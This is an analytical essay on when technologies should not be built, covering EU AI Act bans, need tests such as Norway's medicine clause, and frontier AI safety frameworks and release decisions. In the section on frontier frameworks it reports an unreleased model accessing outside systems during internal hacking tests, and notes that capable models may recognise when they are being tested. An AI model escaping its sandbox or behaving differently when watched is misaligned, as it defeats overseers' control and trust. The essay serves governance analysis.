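In 2020 a leading conference on fairness in computing held a plenary session on when technology should not be built. The organisers, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020), linked this question in *When not to design, build, or deploy* to the broader one of how people can decide collectively "what technologies our societies need and want". The language technologist Tatman (2020) wrote in *What I Won't Build* that she had started out wanting language technology to work equally well for everyone, but had come to think that equal accuracy mattered less than the question "should this be built at all".

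The harm can come from three sources, which Chappidi and Singh separate in their review of ethical concerns. A system may have bad effects on society, such as job losses. Its purpose may itself be wrong, as some people think of weapons. Or making it may do harm, for example by exploiting the labour or resources of communities that are already badly off. A general version of the argument is:

1. If the system works as intended, it will harm certain people, or wrong them.
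2. Nobody can remove the harm without also removing what the system is for.
3. The benefits don't outweigh the harm, or no benefit could justify it.
4. So nobody should build it.

The camera sold to pick out Uyghurs fits this argument well.

A developer may answer that someone else will build the system anyway. That weakens the case for one developer refusing alone, but strengthens the case for a rule that binds everyone. Disagreement over the third premise is a more serious difficulty. People disagree about how much surveillance a fall in crime is worth, and whether any fall could justify it. Critics who can't persuade others may seem to be imposing their own values. But a developer who goes ahead also acts on a contested judgment, and other people bear some of the consequences. The disagreement is therefore a reason to find a fair way of deciding, and isn't by itself a reason to build.

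### How the arguments change with frontier models

A simple formula shows why capability matters. Suppose that a system works a fraction $p$ of the time. When it works it brings a benefit $B$ and does harm $H_w$, and when it fails it does harm $H_f$. Its average value is

$$V = p\,(B - H_w) - (1 - p)\,H_f$$

If the system never works, $p$ is 0 and only the harm from failure remains, the case Raji and colleagues describe. As $p$ rises, the harm from failure counts for less and the value moves towards $B - H_w$. If $H_w$ exceeds $B$, even a system that always works is not worth having. If $H_w$ exceeds $B + H_f$, making the system work more often lowers its value. The formula leaves out wrongs that no benefit can justify, and it treats all harms as if they had a common unit.

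The argument that AI systems should not be built because they don't work is much weaker against frontier models than it was in 2022. That year, Raji and colleagues cited a language model in Google's search engine that presented advice on what not to do during a seizure as advice on what to do. They called fears of losing control of an intelligent system "extremely premature", arguing that a system has to work before it can work too well. Frontier models in late 2026 do skilled work in programming and mathematics, so that reason for dismissing the fears no longer holds. Their skill doesn't show that people will lose control of them, which has to be judged on other evidence.

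A more capable model still can't do an impossible task, such as reading criminality in a face. But when the model is general-purpose, there may be no separate product for a regulator to test. A user can ask it to judge a stranger's honesty from a photograph, and may believe a fluent answer.

The objection to predictive optimization applies to some uses of frontier models, but not to the models themselves. An employer who uses a chatbot to rate job applicants is arguably automating judgment, which counts as predictive optimization only if the system predicts how applicants will perform. More capable models may improve some predictions and explanations, but they won't supply data about unreported crimes or show how a decision will affect the person concerned.

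The more capable a working system is, the more harm it could do. OpenAI would have had little need for stricter hacking safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra if the model had been bad at hacking. Similarly, a model that does a job well threatens more workers than one that does it badly.

The argument from harm is harder to prove against a frontier model because the model has no single purpose. The same skill can help someone attack a computer network or defend it. To justify rejecting a model altogether, critics must show that safeguards and limits on access can't block the bad uses while allowing the good ones. Whether they can depends on how well the safeguards work and who gets access, so a strong argument against releasing the model's weights openly may be weak when applied to giving only selected partners access.

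### The practices that the EU AI Act bans

The EU AI Act bans certain categories of AI practices. Its original eight bans have applied since February 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two more, on intimate images and child sexual abuse material. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the new bans apply from 2 December 2026. Some limits in the table come from Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

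| Practice | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Lawful persuasion |
| Exploiting age, disability or social or economic hardship in ways likely to cause significant harm | Lawful persuasion |
| Scoring people on behaviour or personality, leading to unjustified or unrelated disadvantage | Lawful scoring for a legitimate purpose, including some credit scoring |
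| Predicting that someone will offend, solely from profiling or personality | Support for a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | Face databases that don't serve to recognise people |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons; customers' emotions fall outside the ban |
| Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
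| Identifying people remotely in public in real time for law enforcement | Searches for specific victims or suspects, and specific threats, with authorisation |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Providers of systems not intended for this, if they have adequate safeguards |
| Making child sexual abuse material | The same, and lawful work such as criminal investigation and safety testing |

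A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum notes, however, that responsibility for enforcement is highly fragmented.

The Commission justified the original bans by saying that the practices by their nature violate fundamental rights. That is mainly an argument from harm, although doubts about whether the systems work also played a part. According to Sharma, the first draft of the Act required only notice to users and extra data protection for emotion recognition, until campaigners argued that the technology lacked a scientific basis. Lawmakers then banned it at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses. Those exceptions would make little sense if lawmakers had concluded that no system could detect emotions. Lawmakers seem to have given more weight to the setting,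 because employees and pupils can't easily refuse.

### What a ban by use can't reach

As the Future of Privacy Forum puts it, the EU AI Act prohibits uses or practices of technology, not the technology itself. This suits a product with one purpose, but the provider of a general-purpose model may not know what a customer is doing with it. The European Commission gives the example of a model that can infer emotions. Its provider may be unable to tell whether a customer is an employer or whether a medical exception applies.

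The European Commission still expects providers to build in safeguards where they can, and to forbid banned uses in their terms of use. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists the eight original bans and tells customers not to use the company's services for them. The Commission's guidance states that the prohibitions cover AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user.

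The two new bans put more responsibility on the provider. Under the European Union regulation, a provider may not market a system intended to produce the forbidden images. It also may not market a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Performance therefore matters again for general systems, because someone has to measure how reliably the safeguards work. The regulation also says the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability.

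The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. A company can therefore train a model with any abilities it likes without breaching the Act's ten bans. The bans do cover software that a company or public body builds and uses itself, but only when the use is on the list of banned uses. That list doesn't include heavy internal use of a frontier model to write code, or replacing a profession. Other parts of the Act place duties on makers of general-purpose models, but none of the bans covers a model merely for being too capable.

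The bans also do not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the continued export of systems that are illegal inside the EU.

Open weights raise a separate problem because users can alter a downloaded model. While the new bans were under negotiation, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that they could make open-source providers liable for misuse the providers had taken reasonable care to prevent. The final text covers only results that users can obtain "without requiring significant technical modification", and makes the method of release a factor in judging corrective measures. This protects careful providers, but the market ban may not cover a model that becomes dangerous only after substantial changes. Anyone who uses the altered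 model to make the forbidden images still breaks the law.

Lists of banned uses also tend to come after the harm. The regulation cites the widespread use of image-generating systems for abuse as a reason for acting. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, traces the new bans to amendments by the Council and the Parliament in 2026, since the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such bans. EDRi complains that lawmakers rushed the bans and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing its list. Having to name each misuse of a technology with thousands of uses helps explain both the delay and the haste.

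### The case for building

Refusing a system has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, because nobody reports an incident when people go without help. Chappidi and Singh accept that abandoning a well-designed system can be a loss, and cite research in which members of the public feared this. In 2021 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, recommended banning emotion recognition in federal law enforcement. According to Sharma, it stopped short of a general ban because of "plausible valuable contributions" that deserved more research. The Commission's guidelines mention one possible beneficiary, an autistic person who uses such a system privately. A ban that covers only workplaces and schools allows this use.

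The argument from benefits forgone is therefore weak against a narrow ban but much stronger against refusing a frontier model, because that would mean losing all the model's good uses at once. Even then, the loss is smaller than the model's total value, because older models, other software and trained people remain available. Society loses only the improvement over these alternatives, and only for as long as the refusal lasts. Some developers might also have to show that this improvement meets a real need.

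A second objection is that people often judge technologies too early. If funders had dropped every method that lagged on benchmarks, they might have lost neural networks. People can also dismiss a danger too early, as the 2022 remark about loss of control shows. Since early judgments can be wrong in both directions, it matters which decisions people can reverse. A government can lift a ban when better evidence arrives, although lost time and dispersed research teams may be hard to recover. But nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are public. The case for waiting is therefore stronger before an open release than before a trial with a few partners, since the trial may produce the missing evidence.

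Finally, people are normally free to make things without first proving a need for them, and EU law treats this freedom as a right. EU lawmakers acknowledge in the regulation that its new bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and they defend the bans as closely tailored, proportionate and necessary to protect others. On this view, those who want a ban have to justify it. Wang and colleagues start from the opposite presumption, that anyone who exercises power over others has to justify doing so.

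The two presumptions protect different people, so they conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues demand little of a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday, but a great deal of a court that predicts who will reoffend, because a defendant can't go to another court. Liberty is a strong reason to let someone build and study a system, but a weaker reason to let them impose its effects on people who have no choice. Frontier developers can appeal to liberty to defend much of their research, but they need a further justification when a release creates serious risks for people who never agreed to use the model.

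## Tests of need and the option of doing nothing

Outside AI, some approval systems require someone to show that a product or project is worth having before it goes ahead. Some use a need test, a rule that a product must meet a real need or improve on what exists to win approval. Others require officials to compare a project with doing nothing. The systems differ most in what happens when a product or project is judged not worth having.

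| System | Who asks | When | Compared with what | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's need clause for medicines | The health director, later with a board | Before sale, and again every five years | Medicines already on the market | Could keep the product off the market |
| Norway's Gene Technology Act | The government, on expert advice | Before release or import | No fixed comparison | Can prohibit the product |
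| US environmental impact statement | The federal agency responsible for the project | Before the agency decides | Other options, including no action | None in the statement itself |
| Health technology assessment in England | A public institute, NICE | Around the time of launch | The treatment patients get now | Can deny public funding, but not sale |
| Stage gate for the SPICE climate project | Research funders, advised by a panel | Between the grant and the field trial | No fixed comparison | Could withhold permission for the trial |

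### Norway's need clause

In 1928, Norway began requiring factory-made medicines to be approved before sale. *Less Is More* (Hobæk and Lie, 2019), a history based on the health authorities' archives, found that lawmakers worried less about dangerous drugs than about a flood of useless, heavily advertised ones. A 1938 revision, in force from 1941, added that a medicine must be needed as well as medically justified, so the authorities could now reject a safe and effective drug because doctors already had something as good.

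The law never defined need. Karl Evang, health director from 1938 to 1972, decided on each drug in monthly meetings with doctors and pharmacists he had chosen. From 1964 he shared this power with a board of five. Companies could complain but could not appeal the substance of a decision. Evang argued that the board already contained the country's best medical knowledge, so nobody was qualified to overrule it.

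*Whatever happened to the Norwegian Medical Need Clause?* (Brooks and Geyer, 2016) reconstructs the procedure from interviews and earlier studies. The regulator first asked whether a medical need existed, and if it found none, it evaluated nothing else. Makers of approved drugs then negotiated a price. Approval lasted five years, after which the drug had to pass again. A doctor who wanted an unapproved drug could apply for a special licence, and the authorities granted nearly all such requests, 16,000 of them in 1977. Between 1981 and 1983 the regulator turned down about 40% of applications. Lack of need was a factor in 60% of those refusals, or roughly a quarter of all applications.

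Norway applied the need clause most strictly to antibiotics. It approved three cephalosporin antibiotics between 1965 and 1971, and by 1979 it had refused at least ten more for lack of need. According to Hobæk and Lie, a new one had to be clearly better in some situation than every other antibiotic on the market, not only its close relatives. The board's advisers feared that doctors would prescribe convenient new drugs where penicillin would do, and so speed up the spread of resistant bacteria. Resistance mostly harms people other than the patient who takes the drug, so trials that measure safety and efficacy in individual patients miss it. The need clause allowed officials to take that harm into account when deciding whether to approve a drug.

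### What changed when the clause ended

In 1992 Norway signed the agreement that brought it into the European single market. European law let regulators consider only a drug's quality, safety and efficacy, and the need clause lapsed at the start of 1994. Some of the experts whom Brooks and Geyer interviewed believed the government gave it up to protect the state alcohol monopoly. Few people outside the health administration objected, partly because officials had always applied the clause in private and few doctors knew what they were about to lose.

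Norway had about 2,200 medicinal products in the mid-1990s, compared with 7,000 to 25,000 in European countries outside the Nordic region. Observers expected the number to jump to 3,000 or 4,000 within a few years, but the market grew steadily instead. Regulators approved more near-copies of existing drugs, but prices fell between 1994 and 2004 and spending stayed low.

These figures don't establish whether the clause had much effect. Norway changed its price controls at the same time, and hospitals and public insurers began to do some of the selecting that the regulator had done. Norwegian doctors still prescribe antibiotics cautiously, which Hobæk and Lie attribute partly to habits formed under the clause, but that caution may also be why Norway had the clause.

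The evidence on innovation is weaker still. A 1985 British report warned that restricted lists of this kind were incompatible with a research-based drug industry, citing the lack of such research in Norway. Brooks and Geyer reply that the clause delayed no important drug, and they see clear evidence that it encouraged real advances over imitation. But companies develop drugs for the world market, of which Norway is a tiny part, so its rules can't have changed their research much in either direction. Norway could also refuse near-copies at little risk, because its neighbours licensed them and a doctor could still get one by special licence. The risk would be greater if a large country, or every country at once, did the same.

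### Social benefit in the Gene Technology Act

Norway's *Gene Technology Act* (1993) applies a broader test to genetically modified organisms. The authorities may approve a release only if it poses no risk of harm to health or the environment, and they must also give "considerable weight" to whether it will benefit society and promote sustainable development. Part of the Act's stated purpose is to ensure that use is ethically justifiable. Every application to release an organism must go to public consultation. Products that another country in the European Economic Area has approved under the relevant directive need no second approval, but Norway may still prohibit them.

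The hardest case was a maize called 1507, which resists insects and tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate ammonium. The Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Amendment to the regulations relating to a prohibition* (2017) records the advice the government received. The scientific committee for food safety thought toxic or allergic effects unlikely, and the Environment Agency recommended allowing imports for animal feed and industry. But 15 of the 19 members of the Biotechnology Advisory Board wanted a ban, and the government sided with them. The majority saw no benefit to Norwegian society and thought it wrong to import a crop grown with a weedkiller that Norway prohibits as too dangerous.

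According to *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (2026), a review by the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board (Bioteknologirådet), that is the only time Norway has banned a product on the social criteria alone. The criteria have never decided a case in a product's favour. The board's earlier guidance described a reading of the Act under which a benefit to society could relax the requirement of zero harm. Norway has little legal room to apply this reading, because it may be stricter than the European Union but may not approve what the Union forbids, so in practice the test of benefit only restricts products.

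Experience has made Norwegians question at what stage the social criteria should apply. The Norwegian Public Committee on Gene Technology's *Gene technology in a sustainable future* (2023) supported keeping the criteria, but all the committee's members wanted to exempt field trials to encourage innovation. The Norwegian parliament made that change in 2025. In March 2026 the Environment Agency approved a trial of a blight-resistant potato, the first field trial of a modified organism in the Act's 33 years. Norway had received very few applications of any kind. The criteria may have deterred applicants, or there may have been few potential applicants anyway. Three months after the approval, 10 of the board's 15 members voted to drop the criteria.

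Even someone who supports a need test can accept the exemption for trials, because without a field trial there may be little evidence of whether a crop is useful.

### The no-action alternative

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, a US federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must compare the proposal with alternatives, including no action. No action means not building the road if the proposal is for a new one, but for a forest the agency already manages, it usually means continuing the current management. In 2023 Congress wrote the no-action alternative into the Act itself and required agencies to analyse any environmental damage from not going ahead.

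This comparison can count against doing nothing as well as against the project, unlike the Norwegian test of social benefit. The statement has to include pollution from traffic on the old road as a harm of doing nothing.

The statement can't stop a project, however. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act forbids "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency that has described the advantages of doing nothing may go ahead anyway. The agency also defines the purpose against which it judges the alternatives. If it defines the purpose as building a bridge at a certain place, doing nothing fails by definition, even though a ferry or the existing bridge might be enough to get people across the river. The process also takes years. The Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees it, calculated in 2020 that statements finished between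 2010 and 2018 had taken four and a half years on average.

### Health technology assessment

Health technology assessment is the study of whether a treatment is worth its cost to a health system. In England the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this for the public health service. Its main unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY: one year in full health counts as 1, and a year in poor health counts as less. Assessors divide the extra cost of a new treatment by the extra QALYs it brings:

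$$\text{cost per QALY gained} = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose that a new drug costs £30,000 per patient and adds 2 QALYs compared with no treatment, while the current drug costs £12,000 and adds 1.5. Patients already have the current drug, so the new drug should be compared with that. It costs an extra £18,000 for an extra 0.5 QALYs, or £36,000 per QALY, and would be rejected at a threshold of £30,000 per QALY. Compared with no treatment, it would cost only £15,000 per QALY and would pass. If the maker cuts the price by £4,000, the cost compared with the current drug falls to £28,000 per QALY and the new drug passes.

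A rejection means the health service normally won't pay for the drug, but the company may still sell it privately. Several experts told Brooks and Geyer that this kind of assessment is a new form of the need clause, applied to payment instead of approval.

The threshold matters as much as the formula. NICE long used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the British government agreed to raise it to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a trade deal with the United States. Huseyin Naci and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* (2025) that the drugs NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 had brought patients about 3.75 million QALYs for £75 billion, and that the same money spent on existing services would have brought about 5 million. If they are right, NICE recommended drugs too often because its threshold was higher than the cost of gaining a QALY elsewhere in the health service.

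### The SPICE stage gate

In 2011 a British research project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), planned to float a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a hose. The water would have done no harm, but the project was studying whether a much longer hose could one day carry particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The public research councils funding it therefore required the project to pass a stage gate, a go/no-go decision, before the trial.

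Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), who were involved in the process themselves, describe it in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. An independent panel judged the researchers' plans against five criteria:

1. The team had identified the risks of the trial, and they were manageable and acceptable.
2. The trial complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had a plan to communicate the nature and purpose of the project clearly.
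4. The team had described possible applications and impacts, and had arranged to keep reviewing them.
5. The team had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought.

The panel was satisfied on the first two and asked for more work on the other three. The councils postponed the trial in September 2011, and campaign groups urged them to cancel it. In May 2012 the project's leader cancelled the trial, citing the lack of rules for climate engineering and concern over a patent application that people connected with the project had filed. The laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

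An ordinary safety review would have allowed the balloon flight, since only the last three criteria concerned the trial's purpose. The gate delayed the trial, and the researchers then abandoned it before the panel reached a final verdict. None of the criteria directly addressed whether the world needed the technology or how it compared with other responses to climate change. The case shows that funders can halt a harmless experiment to examine its purpose, but a patent dispute and a public campaign were under way at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the gate changed the outcome.

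### A similar test for AI

AI developers and their customers have few procedures like these. In *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, Parthasarathy, Ravindran and colleagues (2024) recommend discussing in general terms whether an AI solution is required at all before checking whether its data are representative. The most detailed procedure is in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026). They borrow the term "assurance" from accounting, where it covers both a company's records and the processes behind them.

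An outside assessor identifies the people involved in a system, from the organisation's leaders to the communities it affects, and interviews them about each stage of the work. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then grades each stage on a four-level scale and writes a report with recommendations. The first stage, called value proposition, includes a category for alternatives:

| Grade | What the team did | What the evidence supports |
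|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Considered neither the existing approach nor any simpler non-AI option | No reason to think the system beats the status quo |
| Basic | Considered the existing approach | Some reason to think it beats the status quo |
| Intermediate | Also looked at simple non-AI options, in limited depth | Strong reason to think it beats the status quo, and some reason to think it beats simple non-AI options |
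| Industry-leading | Explored enough non-AI options in great depth | Strong reason to think it beats both |

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. The other, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

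The interviews about the tagging tool show why a need test might help. A leader said the project began because the firm was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and a designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". Kim and colleagues conclude that if a team has the resources for only one assessment, the value proposition stage may be the best time for it.

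This is a weak test of the framework, though. The tagging project helped to shape the grading scale, so it can't independently confirm that the scale works. The researchers didn't collect performance data or documents from either system, so nobody checked whether either one beat its alternatives. They also didn't interview anyone from the affected communities. An organisation that gets the lowest grade for alternatives can still carry on, because the framework gives nobody the power to refuse. One expert, a lawyer at a car company, couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for such an assessment.

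### Objections to need tests

People disagree about what counts as need, and a vague rule gives great power to whoever interprets it. Norway's Environment Agency and its Biotechnology Advisory Board disagreed about whether the same maize was acceptable. The board applying the medicines clause once refused an antibiotic as unneeded, then offered to reconsider if the company lowered its price, which suggests that need sometimes meant value for money. Health technology assessment handles the problem better. People still disagree about how much a year of life is worth, but the formula and the threshold are public, so critics such as Naci can work out what is lost as a result.

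Some economists would leave the question to buyers. If people pay for a product, they presumably think it better than the alternatives, and they know their own circumstances better than an official does and find uses that no official would have foreseen. This argument is strong when the buyer bears the consequences and can judge the quality. Antibiotics meet neither condition, since patients rely on a doctor's judgment and resistance harms strangers. The argument fails differently for the tagging tool, because the managers who ordered it weren't the staff who would have used it. Sales of a frontier model show that its customers value it, but they don't measure the harm to people whose jobs or security it threatens.

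Need tests can also protect companies already in the market. The first cephalosporins stayed on sale in Norway while later rivals had to prove a significant advantage. The clause limited this protection, because officials normally counted an identical but cheaper drug as needed and existing drugs had to requalify every five years. A need test for AI without such limits would favour whichever company released its model first. Large companies can also afford assessments more easily, and assessments create business for assessors. The accounting firm PwC sponsors the centre that helped fund the work by Kim and colleagues.

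The most important objection for frontier models is that they have no single use to compare. One of the six experts said that the assurance framework was less applicable to general-purpose systems. Norway's standard for cephalosporins, that a drug be the best choice in at least one situation, would exclude few new frontier models, since almost any of them beats its rivals at something. Requiring a model to beat every alternative at every task would exclude them all. For any rule in between, somebody has to choose which uses count and how much, before the public has had a chance to use the model. Comparing each model with its predecessor is easier, but it requires assuming that the predecessor was worth having.

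A need test therefore suits a hospital or ministry that wants a model for a particular job better than a developer deciding on a release. The no-action alternative is easier to apply to a release because it doesn't require a single measure of benefit. A developer could describe what would probably happen if it kept the model in-house, gave it only to selected partners or waited six months, including the losses from waiting as well as the harms avoided. As with similar descriptions for roads and dams, this one would not bind anyone unless someone other than the developer had the power to act on it.

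## How frontier developers decide whether to release a model

The leading frontier developers each follow a frontier safety framework, a set of rules that the developer writes and publishes to link test results to safeguards and release decisions. These frameworks mainly address whether a model's risks are acceptable, and contain much less about whether the model is worth having, or for whom. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, restricted, delayed or cancelled several models, sometimes for reasons largely unrelated to the thresholds in their frameworks.

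### From a test result to a release

A developer first tests a model against its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that trigger set safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four. A model reaches a threshold if any of these is true:

1. It could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
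2. It could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
3. People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
4. It could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

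A test score doesn't always show whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds. In November 2026 METR, the testing organisation, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of this to help from AI, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). That resembles the fourth threshold. But Anthropic's rule covers AI capabilities as a whole and compares today's pace with the pace before AI contributed much to research. METR's figure therefore doesn't establish whether the threshold has been crossed, and someone has to judge.

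OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

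Crossing a threshold triggers a demand for safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal as a pair of thresholds: if a measure of risk reaches one level, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. An invented example shows why the two have to rise together. Suppose that $N$ people a year try to use a model for an attack, the safeguards stop a share $c$ of them, and each of the others succeeds with probability $p$. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

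$$A = N\,(1 - c)\,p$$

If there are 1,000 attempts a year, safeguards stop 99% of them, and each of the rest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, then $A$ is 0.01, or one attack a century. If a more capable model raises the chance of success to 1 in 10, there is one attack a year with the same safeguards. To get back to one a century, the developer needs safeguards that stop 99.99% of attempts.

Nobody knows these quantities well for a real model. Even if a developer knew them, the formula wouldn't determine whether one attack a century is acceptable. The developer would also need a risk tolerance, which is the greatest harm it will accept and how likely it will allow that harm to be.

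Next the developer has to argue that its safeguards are enough. It may do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. According to Stelling and colleagues, these cases typically rest on one of three claims: the model can't do the dangerous thing, the safeguards would prevent harm even if it could, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The first claim becomes harder to defend as models improve. The third depends on tests of behaviour, and a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

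Full safety cases are still rare. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, treats them as an aspiration and proposes at least requiring structured safety documents for the largest training runs to continue. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which cover its models' capabilities, how they might cause harm, the safeguards, and the overall risk.

Then people inside the company review the evidence. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, and judges how much risk remains. The group recommends to top management whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and management decides. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final say to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer.

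Some developers have recently brought outside organisations into the review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a trial, begun in November 2026, in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic has a similar arrangement with METR, SecureBio and Accenture.

Developers also no longer apply safeguards only at release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. During research, for instance, the company keeps models in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from the outside world.

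### Where the rules call for a halt

Anthropic used to promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It made this commitment in its first policy, from 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

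The company dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. Its policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has promised to stay in line with the stricter list only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The argument for the change is:

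1. The risk to society depends on what all developers do together.
2. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.
3. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.
4. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe.

Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet happened. The second premise also assumes that rivals wouldn't slow down in response. Whether they would is uncertain for a long pause, though it matters little if the pause is short. The argument better supports making an exception for the case it describes than dropping the commitment. A company could promise to pause unless a named rival is about to release a comparable model with weaker safeguards. It would then have to show that the exception applied.

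OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. This implies that it must stop development if it can't provide them. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

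In August 2026 OpenAI started rewriting the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal tests of its hacking ability, and that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened safeguards. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI still used the old framework's thresholds when it classified Astra in September.

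Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model that reaches one may go on general release only after an internal governance body judges the safety case adequate. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind adds that its adoption of these measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Like the other two companies, it leaves itself some room to do less if its rivals do.

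### Risk acceptance in the EU's Code of Practice

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. Its chapter on safety includes an explicit go/no-go decision, which it calls systemic risk acceptance determination. A developer has to:

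1. Identify the systemic risks of its model. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, hacking, and harmful manipulation of people.
2. Define measurable tiers for each risk in advance, at least partly in terms of what the model can do, and explain which tiers are acceptable.
3. Compare the model with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for changes in the model or its surroundings.
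4. Proceed with development, sale or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first make them acceptable, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment.

As written, the fourth step is stricter than Anthropic's policy because it applies regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic allows for such differences by covering legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

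The developer writes and justifies the tiers, however, so a company with a high tolerance for risk can follow the procedure and still release a model that a more cautious company would hold back. The European Commission's AI Office receives the framework and can question it. The procedure also does not compare the model with its alternatives, so a model with acceptable risks passes even if people would gain little from it.

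### How clearly the frameworks provide for a decision

Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They scored each company on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the companies' shortfall doesn't come from unsolved technical problems.

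The frameworks were vague on the points that matter most for a go/no-go decision. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

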